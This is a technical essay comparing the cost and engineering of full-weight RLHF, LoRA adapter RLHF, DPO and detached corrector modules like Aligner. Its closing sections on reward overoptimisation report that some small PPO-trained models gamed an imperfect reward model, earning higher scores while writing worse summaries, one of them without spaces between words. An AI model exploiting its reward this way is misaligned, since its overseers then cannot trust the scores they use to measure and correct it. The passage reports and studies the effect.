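Fully training a 7-billion-parameter module takes 112 GB of memory, at 16 bytes per parameter. RLHF takes 2,520 GB, which is 22.5 times as much. DPO, which trains one model and keeps another frozen, takes 1,260 GB, or 11.25 times as much as the module.

This derivation is a reconstruction, not one the researchers published. It also reproduces their two figures for the smaller model, but those are a tenth of the larger model's figures, and the DPO figures are half the RLHF figures, so the four matches count as only one independent match. Still, the ratio comes out at 22.5 only if a trained parameter takes eight times as much memory as a frozen one, and 16 bytes for a trained parameter and 2 bytes for a frozen one are standard values.

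The assumption that all four models are the same size favors Aligner. InstructGPT's reward models, for example, were far smaller than its largest policy. If the reward and value models had 7 billion parameters each, RLHF on the 70-billion-parameter policy would take 1,386 GB, about 12 times Aligner's memory. GRPO, which drops the value model, would take 1,400 GB even with a full-sized reward model.

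### The same sum with adapters

Now suppose the developer freezes the 70-billion-parameter model and trains adapters that each have 1% as many parameters, or 0.7 billion. The frozen weights take 140 GB of memory, and each adapter takes 11.2 GB. PPO needs one adapter for the policy and one for the value model. Switching off the policy's adapter recovers the reference model without extra memory.

Total memory depends on the reward model. It is 302 GB if the reward model has its own 70-billion-parameter backbone, shared with the value model, and 164 GB if the reward model is a small frozen adapter on the policy's backbone.

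| Procedure | Trained parameters | Frozen parameters | Memory | Relative to Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-weight RLHF | 140 billion | 140 billion | 2,520 GB | 22.5 |
| Full-weight DPO | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1,260 GB | 11.25 |
| Adapter RLHF, separate reward backbone | 1.4 billion | 140 billion | 302 GB | 2.7 |
| Adapter RLHF, shared backbone | 1.4 billion | 70.7 billion | 164 GB | 1.5 |
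| Adapter DPO | 0.7 billion | 70 billion | 151 GB | 1.35 |
| 7-billion-parameter module, all weights | 7 billion | none | 112 GB | 1 |
| 7-billion-parameter module through LoRA | 0.07 billion | 7 billion | 15 GB | 0.14 |

Most of Aligner's advantage therefore comes from not training 70 billion parameters, which adapter RLHF also avoids. Aligner still has an advantage, and training it with LoRA too would restore a factor of 10 to 20. Nobody has shown that an Aligner trained that way works as well as a fully trained one.

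Santacroce and colleagues built both versions of adapter RLHF. Their Hydra-RLHF method, which merges the supervised model and the reward model into one backbone, cut the time per sample by up to 65% compared with ordinary PPO through LoRA. They also found that PPO with full training needed more than three times as much memory as supervised fine-tuning, whereas PPO through LoRA needed less than supervised fine-tuning. The calculations above give the same order but put full PPO at only 2.25 times supervised fine-tuning (2,520 GB against 1,120 GB), so they probably understate PPO's memory use.

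The main omission from these sums is activations, the intermediate results that the software keeps to compute gradients. They take more memory as the batch size and the length of the text grow. The sums also leave out the memory that the policy uses while it generates answers, and the cost of the data.

Total memory matters less to a developer who already owns many GPUs. Biderman and colleagues point out that training software can divide the 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model among eight GPUs, at 14 GB each. Training the same model with LoRA on a single GPU takes 15 GB, so LoRA saves no memory per GPU in this comparison. For a 70-billion-parameter model, however, full training with Adam over eight GPUs needs 140 GB on each one, more than the 80 GB that an H100 holds, while LoRA needs 19 GB. On the assumptions above, full-weight RLHF would need at least 32 H100s before counting activations,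 and adapter RLHF would need three or four.

### Savings in practice

Sidahmed and colleagues found that adapters roughly matched full training on quality in the largest models they tried, and they also measured the savings in memory and time. The table gives LoRA's peak memory as a share of full training's, and its speed relative to full training.

| Task | Reward model: memory | Reward model: speed | Reinforcement learning: memory | Reinforcement learning: speed |
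|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 43% | 1.6× | 80% | 1.3× |
| Helpfulness | 48% | 1.5× | 75% | 1.15× |
| Reddit summaries | 50% | 1.7× | 75% | 1.15× |
| Message summaries | – | – | 80% | 1.05× |
| Phone actions | 56% | 1.9× | 74% | 1.2× |
| Visual questions | 74% | 1.15× | 74% | 1.24× |

(Their text gives a narrower range of 1.15 to 1.24 for the speed of reinforcement learning, which doesn't fit their own results for harmlessness and message summaries.)

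A saving of a quarter is much smaller than the calculated drop from 2,520 GB to 302 GB. Keeping four separate frozen backbones instead of sharing one would explain only part of the difference, because LoRA would still need only 582 GB, or 23% of the full-weight figure. For LoRA to need 75% in that setup, activations and everything else left out of the calculation would have to take about twice as much memory as all the weights, gradients and optimiser averages of the full-weight run, which is possible with long texts and large batches. An optimiser that stores less than Adam would also shrink the saving, and the memory figures are a compiler's estimates. The calculation alone is therefore not a sound basis for budgeting for an eightfold saving.

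The gain in speed is modest for reinforcement learning because the researchers timed the whole loop, including writing and scoring answers, which LoRA doesn't make faster. For reward models, they timed only the learning step.

Thinking Machines derived how much LoRA can save in the learning step. Take a square weight matrix with $N$ rows and columns. For each token, the forward pass multiplies the input by the matrix, which takes $N^2$ multiplications. The backward pass takes another $N^2$ to send the error signal to earlier layers and a further $N^2$ to work out how the matrix itself should change. LoRA skips that last calculation for the frozen matrix and instead does $6NR$ multiplications for its two thin matrices of rank $R$:

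$$\frac{\text{LoRA}}{\text{full training}}=\frac{2N^2+6NR}{3N^2}=\frac{2}{3}+\frac{2R}{N}$$

With $N=4096$, LoRA takes 67% as much computation as full training at rank 8 and 79% at rank 256. The saving disappears at a rank of about 683. The formula omits the attention calculation, which takes a lot of computation for long texts.

The same counting gives a rough figure for the whole loop, assuming four models of equal size, one update per batch, and one unit of work per forward pass. Writing the answer takes one unit, as does each pass through the reference, reward and value models. Updating the policy and value models takes three units each, for a total of ten. LoRA reduces each update to two units and the total to eight, so the loop should run 1.25 times as fast, which is near the top of the range that Sidahmed and colleagues measured. Real gains should usually be lower, because a model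 writes tokens one at a time, so writing takes up a larger share of the time than of the arithmetic.

*Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that LoRA reduced the computation in the backward pass by 43 to 50%, but reduced the computation in a full PPO step by only 25 to 30%. The policy had 675,609 parameters and was not a language model.

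LoRA can train more slowly than full training, even though it requires less arithmetic. Biderman and colleagues timed supervised training on eight H100 GPUs and found that LoRA processed about 15% fewer tokens per second than full training at the same batch size. LoRA adds many small operations, and the researchers used a public library without optimising it. Higher ranks were slower still. LoRA reduced peak memory by about 40% with small batches but only about 15% with large ones, where activations take up most of the memory. These measurements are for supervised training, but PPO's learning step has the same kind of overhead.

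Other measurements favour LoRA much more. Mao and colleagues cite a test on Llama 2 7B, with one example per batch, in which LoRA needed 23 GB instead of 60 GB and trained 1.9 times as fast. The card held only 24 GB, so the full run must have used some other arrangement, which may explain part of the speed difference. In *SRPO*, LoRA used 34% of full training's memory according to the text, or 27 to 28% according to a figure caption. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, PPO with LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA ran on two GPUs instead of eight. These results don't really conflict, because LoRA saves the most memory when weights and optimiser averages fill it, and the least when activations do.

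A cheaper step saves money only if the run doesn't need more steps. Sidahmed and colleagues report that LoRA and full training took a similar number of steps. In supervised training on mathematics questions, however, Biderman and colleagues found that rank-256 LoRA reached its best score after eight passes through the data and full training after four, which would more than cancel a one-third saving per step. On code questions, LoRA reached its best score first. Thinking Machines found that very large batches hurt LoRA more than full training, regardless of rank, also in supervised training. That could matter to a developer who wants to speed up a run by spreading it over many GPUs, although both methods learned best with smaller batches.

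Published training times seldom show which approach costs less to train, because the hardware differs. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025), for instance, PPO took 106 minutes on one A100 GPU, while DPO with LoRA took 150 minutes on one A40, a slower card.

### The cost of each answer

Neither full-weight RLHF nor a merged adapter adds computation when the model generates an answer. An adapter kept separate adds a fraction $2R/N$ to the computation for each adapted matrix, or about 0.4% at rank 8 in the example above. However, separate adapters can save a lot of memory. Serving ten customers with ten fully trained 70-billion-parameter models takes 1,400 GB for the weights, whereas one frozen model with ten adapters, each 1% of its size, takes 154 GB.

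A corrector such as Aligner costs more to run. A language model does roughly two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. Let the upstream model have $M$ parameters and the module $m$, and let the prompt, draft and correction have $P$, $D$ and $C$ tokens. The upstream model processes $P+D$ tokens, and the module then reads both and writes the correction, so the module adds

$$\frac{m}{M}\times\frac{P+D+C}{P+D}$$

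to the computation. With a short prompt and a correction as long as the draft, the second factor is 2. A 7-billion-parameter module then adds 20% to the cost of a 70-billion-parameter model, but 200% to the cost of a 7-billion-parameter one. Long prompts make the module relatively cheaper. For a 300-token summary of a 3,000-token document, it adds 11% to the larger model's work.

The increase also depends on answer length. Ji and colleagues report that correction shortened Llama2-70B-Chat's answers from an average of 286 to 210, in units they don't name. At those lengths, correction adds about 17%. It lengthened Claude 2's answers from 26 to 90. If a 70-billion-parameter model wrote such short drafts, correcting them would add 44%.

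Ji and colleagues admit that the extra inference is a limitation. They found that Aligner took about as long to run as a Llama 2 chat model of the same size, called the increase tolerable, and suggested reducing it with correctors of half a billion parameters. A corrector that small would add only 1.4% to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model, but it might not be able to correct the larger model's drafts.

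This extra computation makes Aligner's win over Llama2-13B-Chat less impressive. Llama2-7B-Chat with a 7-billion-parameter Aligner uses the equivalent of about 21 billion parameters per answer token, 7 billion to draft the answer and 14 billion to read and rewrite it. That is about 60% more computation than the 13-billion-parameter model needs. The method looks better at the next model size, where Llama2-13B-Chat with a 13-billion-parameter Aligner did slightly worse than Llama2-70B-Chat but used only a little over half the computation.

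Aligner also takes little compute compared with other methods that leave the upstream model's weights unchanged. Best-of-N sampling has the upstream model write several answers and keeps the one that scores highest, so best-of-five requires generating five times as much text as a single answer. On the same risky-prompt tests as before, Ji and colleagues found that Aligner beat best-of-five by an average of 12 to 15 points on helpfulness and 13 to 19 on harmlessness. Its lead over best-of-ten was no smaller, which raises some doubt about how well the scorer chose. Having a model criticise and revise its own answer also takes a lot of compute, since the upstream model has to write both the criticism and the new answer.

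A module that adjusts tokens reads and writes the text only once, alongside the upstream model, so it increases computation by $m/M$, the module's parameter count divided by the model's. A 1-billion-parameter module adds about 13% to the computation of an 8-billion-parameter model. Zhu and colleagues' adjustable layer is much smaller but roughly doubles the computation at most settings, because the model has to compute each token's scores twice.

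### How much traffic uses up the saving

A corrector saves computation once, during training, and gives some back with every answer. The saving runs out after

$$A^*=\frac{C_{\text{RLHF}}-C_{\text{module}}}{2m\,(P+D+C)}$$

answers, where $C_{\text{RLHF}}$ and $C_{\text{module}}$ are the computation that each procedure needs for training.

By the count above, full-weight RLHF does the equivalent of about ten forward passes for each token it trains on, or $20M$ operations. With short prompts, the corrector does two forward passes per answer token, or $4m$ operations. If we ignore the small amount of computation needed to train the module, the corrector adds less computation than RLHF until users have received $20M/4m=5M/m$ times as many tokens as the RLHF run processed. With a 7-billion-parameter module, that is 50 times as many for a 70-billion-parameter upstream model and 5 times as many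 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

InstructGPT's PPO run used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, which scales down to roughly 24 for a 70-billion-parameter policy, or about $2.1\times10^{21}$ operations. Training Aligner for three passes over 50,000 examples would take less than 1% of that, even if every example filled its 2,048-token limit. But using the 7-billion-parameter Aligner to correct a 300-token draft into a 300-token answer takes $2\times7\times10^9\times600=8.4\times10^{12}$ operations. These corrections would cancel the training savings after about 245 million answers, which is eight months at a million answers a day or under four weeks at ten million.

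If the alternative is adapter RLHF, the figure drops to just under 200 million, because the adapter run takes about 80% as much computation. With a 7-billion-parameter upstream model, the figure is about 23 million.

These figures are rough and could change a lot under other assumptions. A developer whose reinforcement learning runs are ten times larger than OpenAI's was in 2022 would take ten times as long to reach the limit. If a module works unchanged on the next upstream model, it saves another RLHF run, so the limit should be compared with the traffic per version. But generating tokens one at a time uses hardware inefficiently, which makes serving more expensive than the operation count suggests and brings the limit closer.

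If both methods reach the same quality, a large consumer service would probably spend less with RLHF, and a specialist tool with modest traffic would spend less with a module. Adapter RLHF keeps its saving over full-weight RLHF at any level of traffic once the developer has merged the adapter.

### The price of the data

Collecting human data may cost more than computation. Full-weight and adapter RLHF need the same human comparisons, so their data costs are the same. A corrector can also learn from those comparisons, but it probably does best with corrections that people have to write specifically for it.

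Ji and colleagues employed 28 full-time annotators in Beijing at an estimated $8.02 to $9.07 an hour, more than twice the local minimum wage. The annotators wrote about 13,550 of the 50,000 corrections. The researchers don't report how long each correction took, but at an assumed ten minutes, those written by annotators would cost about $18,000 to $20,500, and having people write all 50,000 would cost $67,000 to $76,000. Using GPT-4 to write many of them presumably lowered the cost, though it also made the module dependent on another company's model. The project also employed quality inspectors, who aren't included in the wage figures.

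Choosing the better of two answers is quicker than rewriting one. At an assumed two minutes each and the same wages, 50,000 comparisons would cost about 13,000 to 15,000 dollars. If a GPU sustains 200 trillion operations a second and rents for 3 dollars an hour, the 24 petaflop/s-days of PPO would cost about 8,600 dollars, less than the labels, and an adapter would save about 1,700 of that. Both the speed and the rental price are guesses, but they suggest that the adapter's main benefit for a run of this size is that training fits on far fewer GPUs. Expert annotators, or wages in richer countries, would make the labels even more expensive relative to computing.

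### The missing measurement

No published experiment has compared the costs of all three approaches on the same basis. Sidahmed and colleagues did not test a detached module or report serving costs. Ji and colleagues did not test an adapter, and they reported training resources only as ratios.

To settle which approach costs less, researchers could start with one supervised model and one budget for human labels. They would train one copy with full-weight RLHF and another with adapter RLHF, tuning the learning rate separately for each, and train a corrector for a third copy left unchanged. They would stop each run when human judges preferred its answers to the starting model's at a set rate, the same for all three, and record the GPU-hours, the peak memory over the whole training loop and the hours of annotation. They would then serve all three systems on the same hardware with the same stream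 of requests and measure the cost and delay per thousand answers. Running the experiment with upstream models of 7 and 70 billion parameters would test whether the traffic at which the corrector's added running cost exceeds its training savings grows with the size of the model.

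## Which approach takes less engineering work

PPO takes a lot of engineers' time because each training step passes the same answers through several programs that must agree on small details. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts and documents more than 20 such details. Its models had only 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

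### One PPO step as a systems problem

A step begins with the policy writing answers to a batch of prompts, usually on separate inference software such as vLLM or SGLang, which generates text faster than training software does. Each answer should finish with an end-of-text token. The software pads shorter texts to make all the texts in a batch the same length, and programmers commonly reuse the end-of-text token as padding. Huang and colleagues advise against this. Training code ignores padding, so it then ignores the real end-of-text token too, and the model never learns to stop and often keeps writing.

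The reward model then scores the answers. It produces a number at every token, but its training makes only the number at the end-of-text token meaningful. In one example the valid score was 0.65, and reading it two tokens too early would have given −1.83. An answer that runs into the length limit has no valid score, so the researchers gave such answers a fixed score of −1.

The next job is to estimate an advantage for each token:

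$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\big(r_{t+l}+\gamma V_{t+l+1}-V_{t+l}\big)$$

$V$ is the value model's estimate at each position. The reward $r$ is the KL penalty at every token, plus the reward model's score at the last one. With the paper's settings, $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.95$, a surprisingly good score counts in full for the last token and at 36% for the token 20 places earlier. An indexing mistake can credit the wrong tokens without crashing the program.

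During the update, PPO computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. Many training programs use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. This makes two passes over the same token give different probabilities, so the ratio isn't 1 even before the weights have changed, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off to avoid this.

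The best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat the human-written summaries in nearly 80% of comparisons, with GPT-3.5 as judge. Two runs of the smallest model ended with higher rewards but won less than 20% of comparisons, and one of them had learned to leave out the spaces between words. An engineer who looked only at the reward curve would have thought these runs were going well.

The step ends when the trainer sends the new weights to the generator. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a system that sends about 260 GB after every step. The network delivers the data to each receiving machine in about 0.7 seconds, but the whole update takes 15 to 18 seconds because the software has to gather the weights from many GPUs, convert their names and layout, and load them. In one version, the receiving software kept every buffer until it ran out of memory.

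Larger fleets make the transfer slower. *Miles v0.1* reports 53 seconds per update for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, using ordinary broadcast. Direct transfers between machines cut this to 7 seconds, but they work only for model families whose weight names engineers have mapped between the two programs. On a single machine, they are slower than broadcast. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports 1.3 seconds for models of this size with purpose-built software. The generator must also discard intermediate results it cached under the old weights. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes resetting this cache at every update and holding back any generation step in progress, so that no step mixes two versions of the weights.

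### When the generator and trainer disagree

Even with identical weights, the inference and training software assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. They add the same numbers in different orders, and because computers round as they add, the order changes the result.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect by comparing vLLM with a generator the researchers built, whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. They used verifiable rewards for mathematics to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that routes each token through a few of its many expert blocks. With vLLM, the model's score on competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280, while with the matching generator it reached 0.534.

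The usual monitoring may miss the problem. In a GRPO run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the standard estimates of KL divergence stayed nearly flat. *LongCat-Next* (2026) traces collapses to a few tokens, or even one, that the generator gave a probability above 0.4 and the trainer gave about 0.01. An average over thousands of tokens would hide a mismatch on so few.

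The common remedy multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the generator's, up to a cap. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show why one cap for all tokens works unevenly. If the trainer gives a token probability $p$, the ratio is

$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures the disagreement between the programs. With $e^{\varepsilon}=3$, a token at $p=0.5$ has a ratio of 2, but one at $p=0.99$ has a ratio of only 1.02. A fixed cap therefore mostly affects tokens that the model was unsure about. Yu and colleagues use a cap that tightens as $p$ rises, and it gave the best average on mathematics tests for all three models they tried. But when they let it become tighter than the rounding in the stored probabilities, average accuracy dropped from 34.78 to 29.02. Few engineers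 would guess that such a small detail could cost almost six points.

Researchers haven't settled on a remedy. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the mismatch as a problem that develops during training, and its remedy is to halve the learning rate repeatedly. *Miles v0.1* can make the two programs agree exactly, but only for two small Qwen3 models, and it slows generation. All of this evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards. RLHF uses the same software, so it has the same mismatch, though the effect may be smaller for short conversational replies than for long mathematical solutions.

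Most developers don't write the RLHF training loop themselves. *HybridFlow* (2024) describes a framework in which users define an RLHF procedure in a few lines of code and the software moves data between models. This removes much of the initial programming, but engineers still have to work out why a particular run collapsed.

### What adapters remove from the loop

Adapter RLHF keeps all of these steps and nearly all of their failure modes. The policy still writes answers, a reward model still scores them, and the end-of-text token still has to be correct. According to *Miles v0.1*, LoRA lightens the training step and the weight update, but not generation. The mismatch between trainer and generator also remains. In one of the framework's tested recipes, the trainer uses 16-bit numbers while the generator runs an 8-bit copy of the frozen model.

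LoRA simplifies the hardware layout. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, kalomaze trained a 4-billion-parameter model using one H100 for training and another for generation. LoRA could process four packed sequences at a time without running out of memory, compared with one for full training. At a much larger scale, the developers of Miles used LoRA in their release-day recipes for Kimi K3 and a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 because the models would not otherwise have fit on the cluster.

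Adapters are usually small enough that transferring their weights takes little time, except over slow connections. In *Train High, Ship Low*, Li, Ju and Voigt (2026) report that a rank-64 adapter for Qwen3-1.7B is 139.5 MB. Sending it over a 62.5-megabit link takes about 18 seconds, longer than the 15 seconds of computation in each update. The full model, at roughly 3.4 GB, would take more than seven minutes. They instead send compressed gradients, and each generator repeats the optimiser's calculation. This used 1.6% of the traffic, and the model solved 81.6% of logic puzzles within four attempts, compared with 83.2% when they sent the whole adapter. However, every generator has to keep its own copy of the optimiser's state, which adds software to maintain.

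Adapters add some engineering work. In Miles, the trainer, export code and generator must all handle the same adapted layers, and a model can fail in one of the three even if its layers have familiar names. The framework's faster transfer methods don't support adapters. kalomaze notes that a run is certain to work with vLLM's adapter serving only if it trains just the LoRA matrices, but the library used in those experiments also trains some small layers in full by default. *PreFT* (2026), which covers another kind of adapter, describes custom code for loading each update into the running generator, because restarting it every time would take far too long.

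Engineers also have to retune the learning rate, which depends on the rule that scales the adapter. kalomaze found that the usual factor $\alpha/r$ made adapters of higher rank $r$ learn more slowly at a fixed $\alpha$, and used $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$ instead. At rank 64 the two rules differ by a factor of eight, so copying a learning rate from another project without its scaling rule can ruin a comparison.

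DPO probably saves more engineering work than LoRA. It needs no generator during training, so there are no weight transfers and no mismatch between generator and trainer, whether the developer trains an adapter or the whole model. DPO may reduce quality somewhat. Huang and colleagues found that DPO models predicted held-out preferences less accurately than separate reward models at all three model sizes, with four random seeds each.

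### What a detached module needs instead

A detached module replaces much of this loop with other requirements, which depend on where the module intervenes.

| Requirement | Module that corrects finished answers | Module that adjusts tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Drafts paired with corrections | Preferred answers, or a reward function |
| Access to the upstream model | Its text | Its token probabilities |
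| Shared vocabulary | Unnecessary | Necessary |
| Position in serving | After the upstream model | Alongside it, at every token |

A corrector such as Aligner is the easiest of these systems to train, because a failed run is much easier to diagnose when the targets don't change. The difficult part is getting good corrections. IPA, Lu and colleagues' token-level module, saves much less work because it keeps the whole reinforcement learning loop and adds another model to the generation step.

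Both kinds of module make serving harder. Engineers have to decide whether users receive the uncorrected draft or nothing if the corrector fails or times out. They also have to stop it from damaging text meant for other programs, such as computer code, where one missing bracket can cause an error. A token-level module must stay synchronized with the upstream model throughout the answer. A developer with a good training team and a simple serving system could reasonably find RLHF less trouble.

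### Serving and rolling back adapters

LoRA's clearest engineering advantage comes after deployment. Because the adapters share the frozen matrix $W$, a server can compute $Wx$ for a whole batch of requests, then add $\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$ using the adapter specified in each request. Engineers can give a customer a new adapter without changing anyone else's. *Miles v0.1* describes an experimental extension of this to training, in which each adapter has its own data, reward and optimiser state, and the trainer sends the generators only the adapters that have changed.

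To roll back an unmerged adapter, engineers direct requests to an earlier file. The server must also discard results cached under the withdrawn adapter, for the same reason that Laguna's developers reset their cache during training. For an 8.1-billion-parameter Llama model, a rank-32 adapter has about 84 million parameters. Stored as 16-bit numbers, it takes up 168 MB, compared with about 16 GB for the model, so ten old versions would fit in 1.7 GB.

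Developers can also roll back a fully trained model by keeping the previous version and switching traffic to it. This is simple, but it requires loading a complete model or keeping a second one running. Rolling back a merged adapter requires the same. Developers can switch off a detached module as quickly as an unmerged adapter, provided that the upstream model is safe to use alone.

### Replacing the base model

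The adapter's advantage largely disappears when the developer replaces the base model. If the new matrices have different dimensions, $BA$ can't be added to them. If the dimensions match, the adapter will load without an error but may not work properly, because training fitted $A$ and $B$ to the patterns that the old model produced in each layer, and the new model may not represent the same things in the same way. It is safest to assume that every new base version needs a newly trained adapter, so a company with 200 customer adapters would have to repeat and check 200 training runs.

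Teams using full-weight RLHF also have to repeat the training, but usually for one model instead of 200. With either approach, they can reuse the prompts and human comparisons, although the comparisons may be out of date.

A corrector of finished text can work with a new upstream model without retraining because it needs only text. Aligner did so, but it usually helped unfamiliar models only a little, and a small version made Llama 3.1 8B's answers worse. The new model may write better than the corrector can, so the corrector's owner still has to test the combination. A token-level module can be reused only if the new model keeps the old vocabulary.

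### Adding one preference after another

Developers often want to add a preference to a model that is already in use. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to a preference the model learned earlier. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO through a rank-32 adapter on one objective, then continued training the same adapter on another. They tested four pairs of objectives, each in both orders.

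The table shows accuracy on fixed pairs of answers. A pair counts as correct if the trained model favours the preferred answer more than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change.

| Data | Order of training | First objective, before second stage | First objective, after | Second objective, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% | 57.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% | 59.7% |
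| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% | 59.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% | 83.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% | 95.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions, then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | 86.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% | 87.9% |

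The second stage lowered accuracy on the first objective by 6 to 11 points in five of the eight runs. In the other three, accuracy rose slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance. Final accuracy on every objective was within four points whichever objective came first, so training seems to have reached a compromise between the two rather than the second erasing the first.

Averages can also hide losses on individual pairs. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average margin in favour of the more helpful answer rose from 0.62 to 1.23, while accuracy fell by about ten points. The margin must have risen a lot on a few pairs and fallen on many others.

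Bhandari and colleagues found that the updates for the two objectives were almost perpendicular, and take this as a sign that the objectives don't directly oppose each other. This is weak evidence, because with 84 million parameters almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. They also ran each training order with only one random seed and didn't test full-weight training, so the study doesn't show whether adapters protect earlier preferences better than full-weight training does.

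The practical lesson is to rerun the old tests after every new stage and save each stage's adapter. An engineer can then easily return to the adapter from before the second stage, but can't easily remove the first preference while keeping the second, because one adapter now contains both.

### Adapters with adjustable preferences

One way around this is to train an adapter for each objective and adjust the balance later. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, call their version LambdaMix. It computes each layer's weights as

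$$W(\lambda)=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{t}\lambda_t B_tA_t$$

where the $\lambda_t$ add up to one and give the weight of each objective. During training, the system picks a $\lambda$, generates a group of answers with that mixture, scores every answer on every objective and combines the scores using the same $\lambda$. The adapters thus learn to work together at many settings. Afterwards, the developer changes the balance by changing $\lambda$, with no further training.

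The main test used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, so it is closer to RLHF than most recent adapter research. On Qwen3.5-9B, moving $\lambda$ from one end of its range to the other changed the helpfulness score by 1.93 and the harmlessness score by 1.98. Stating the desired balance in the prompt, the most responsive of the comparable methods on this model, changed them by only 0.30 and 0.38. With equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, ahead of all ten adapters trained separately for fixed balances.

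The joint training seems to make the control work. When the researchers varied the reward weights but always generated with an equal mixture, the two ranges shrank to 0.14 and 0.17. The table compares what each method needed on Qwen3.5-9B.

| Method | Training runs | Answers generated | Stored parameters | Available balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference stated in the prompt | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million | Any |
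| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
| Merging two separate adapters | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
| Routing between adapters | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million | Any |
| Five separate adapters | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million | Five |

One exception is Olmo 3 7B, where routing between adapters offered better trade-offs overall. Individual answers can also move the wrong way. As the weight on helpfulness rose, the harmlessness score for one prompt about manipulative marketing fell from 10.6 to 5.8, then rose to 7.8. The scores come from automatic reward models, not people, and Karouzos and Aletras tested only two objectives at a time. Before releasing an adjustable system, engineers also have to test a range of settings instead of one model.

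### Measuring the work

None of these papers and system descriptions reports how many hours engineers spent. Lines of code and the number of training runs are poor substitutes, because a one-line padding error can take longer to find than a new feature takes to write.

A useful study would give similarly experienced teams the same base model, data and quality target, and have each build one of the three systems with existing frameworks. It would log hours separately for data preparation, programming, tuning and debugging, and count failed runs. Each team would then add a preference, withdraw a faulty release and move to a new base model. These later tasks matter most because the first two should be easy with an adapter and the third hard, while the difficulty of the third with a corrector would depend on how much better the new model writes.

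## How far each approach depends on a well-designed reward

Two of Huang and colleagues' smallest summarising models earned higher rewards while writing much worse summaries, and one of them stopped putting spaces between words. The reward model overrated text like that, and PPO optimised hard enough to exploit the error. Training can also fail when the reward is good, for example because the learning rate is too high, and then the measured reward usually falls too. The accuracy of the reward, the strength of the optimisation and the stability of training are therefore separate questions. LoRA's reputation for protecting models from bad rewards rests mostly on evidence about stability.

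### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the standard measurements. Measuring true quality throughout many runs would take a huge number of human judgements, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of those labels, optimised answers against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

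The study compared two ways of optimising against the same imperfect proxy reward. PPO trains the model, while best-of-$n$ sampling leaves it frozen, generates $n$ answers to a prompt, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

For best-of-n, an exact formula gives the KL divergence from the starting model. Let $u$ be the share of the model's possible answers that score below the chosen one. For a single random answer, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, which gives

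$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at $n=16$, 5.9 at $n=1{,}000$, and only 10 at $n=60{,}000$.

Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

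The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, best-of-16 would gain 0.90, best-of-148 would reach the peak of 1.00, and best-of-60,000 would fall back to 0.66. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

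PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage, and Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare different methods. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO eventually reached a higher gold score. Best-of-n leaves the model frozen, but this gave no special protection against overoptimizing the proxy reward.

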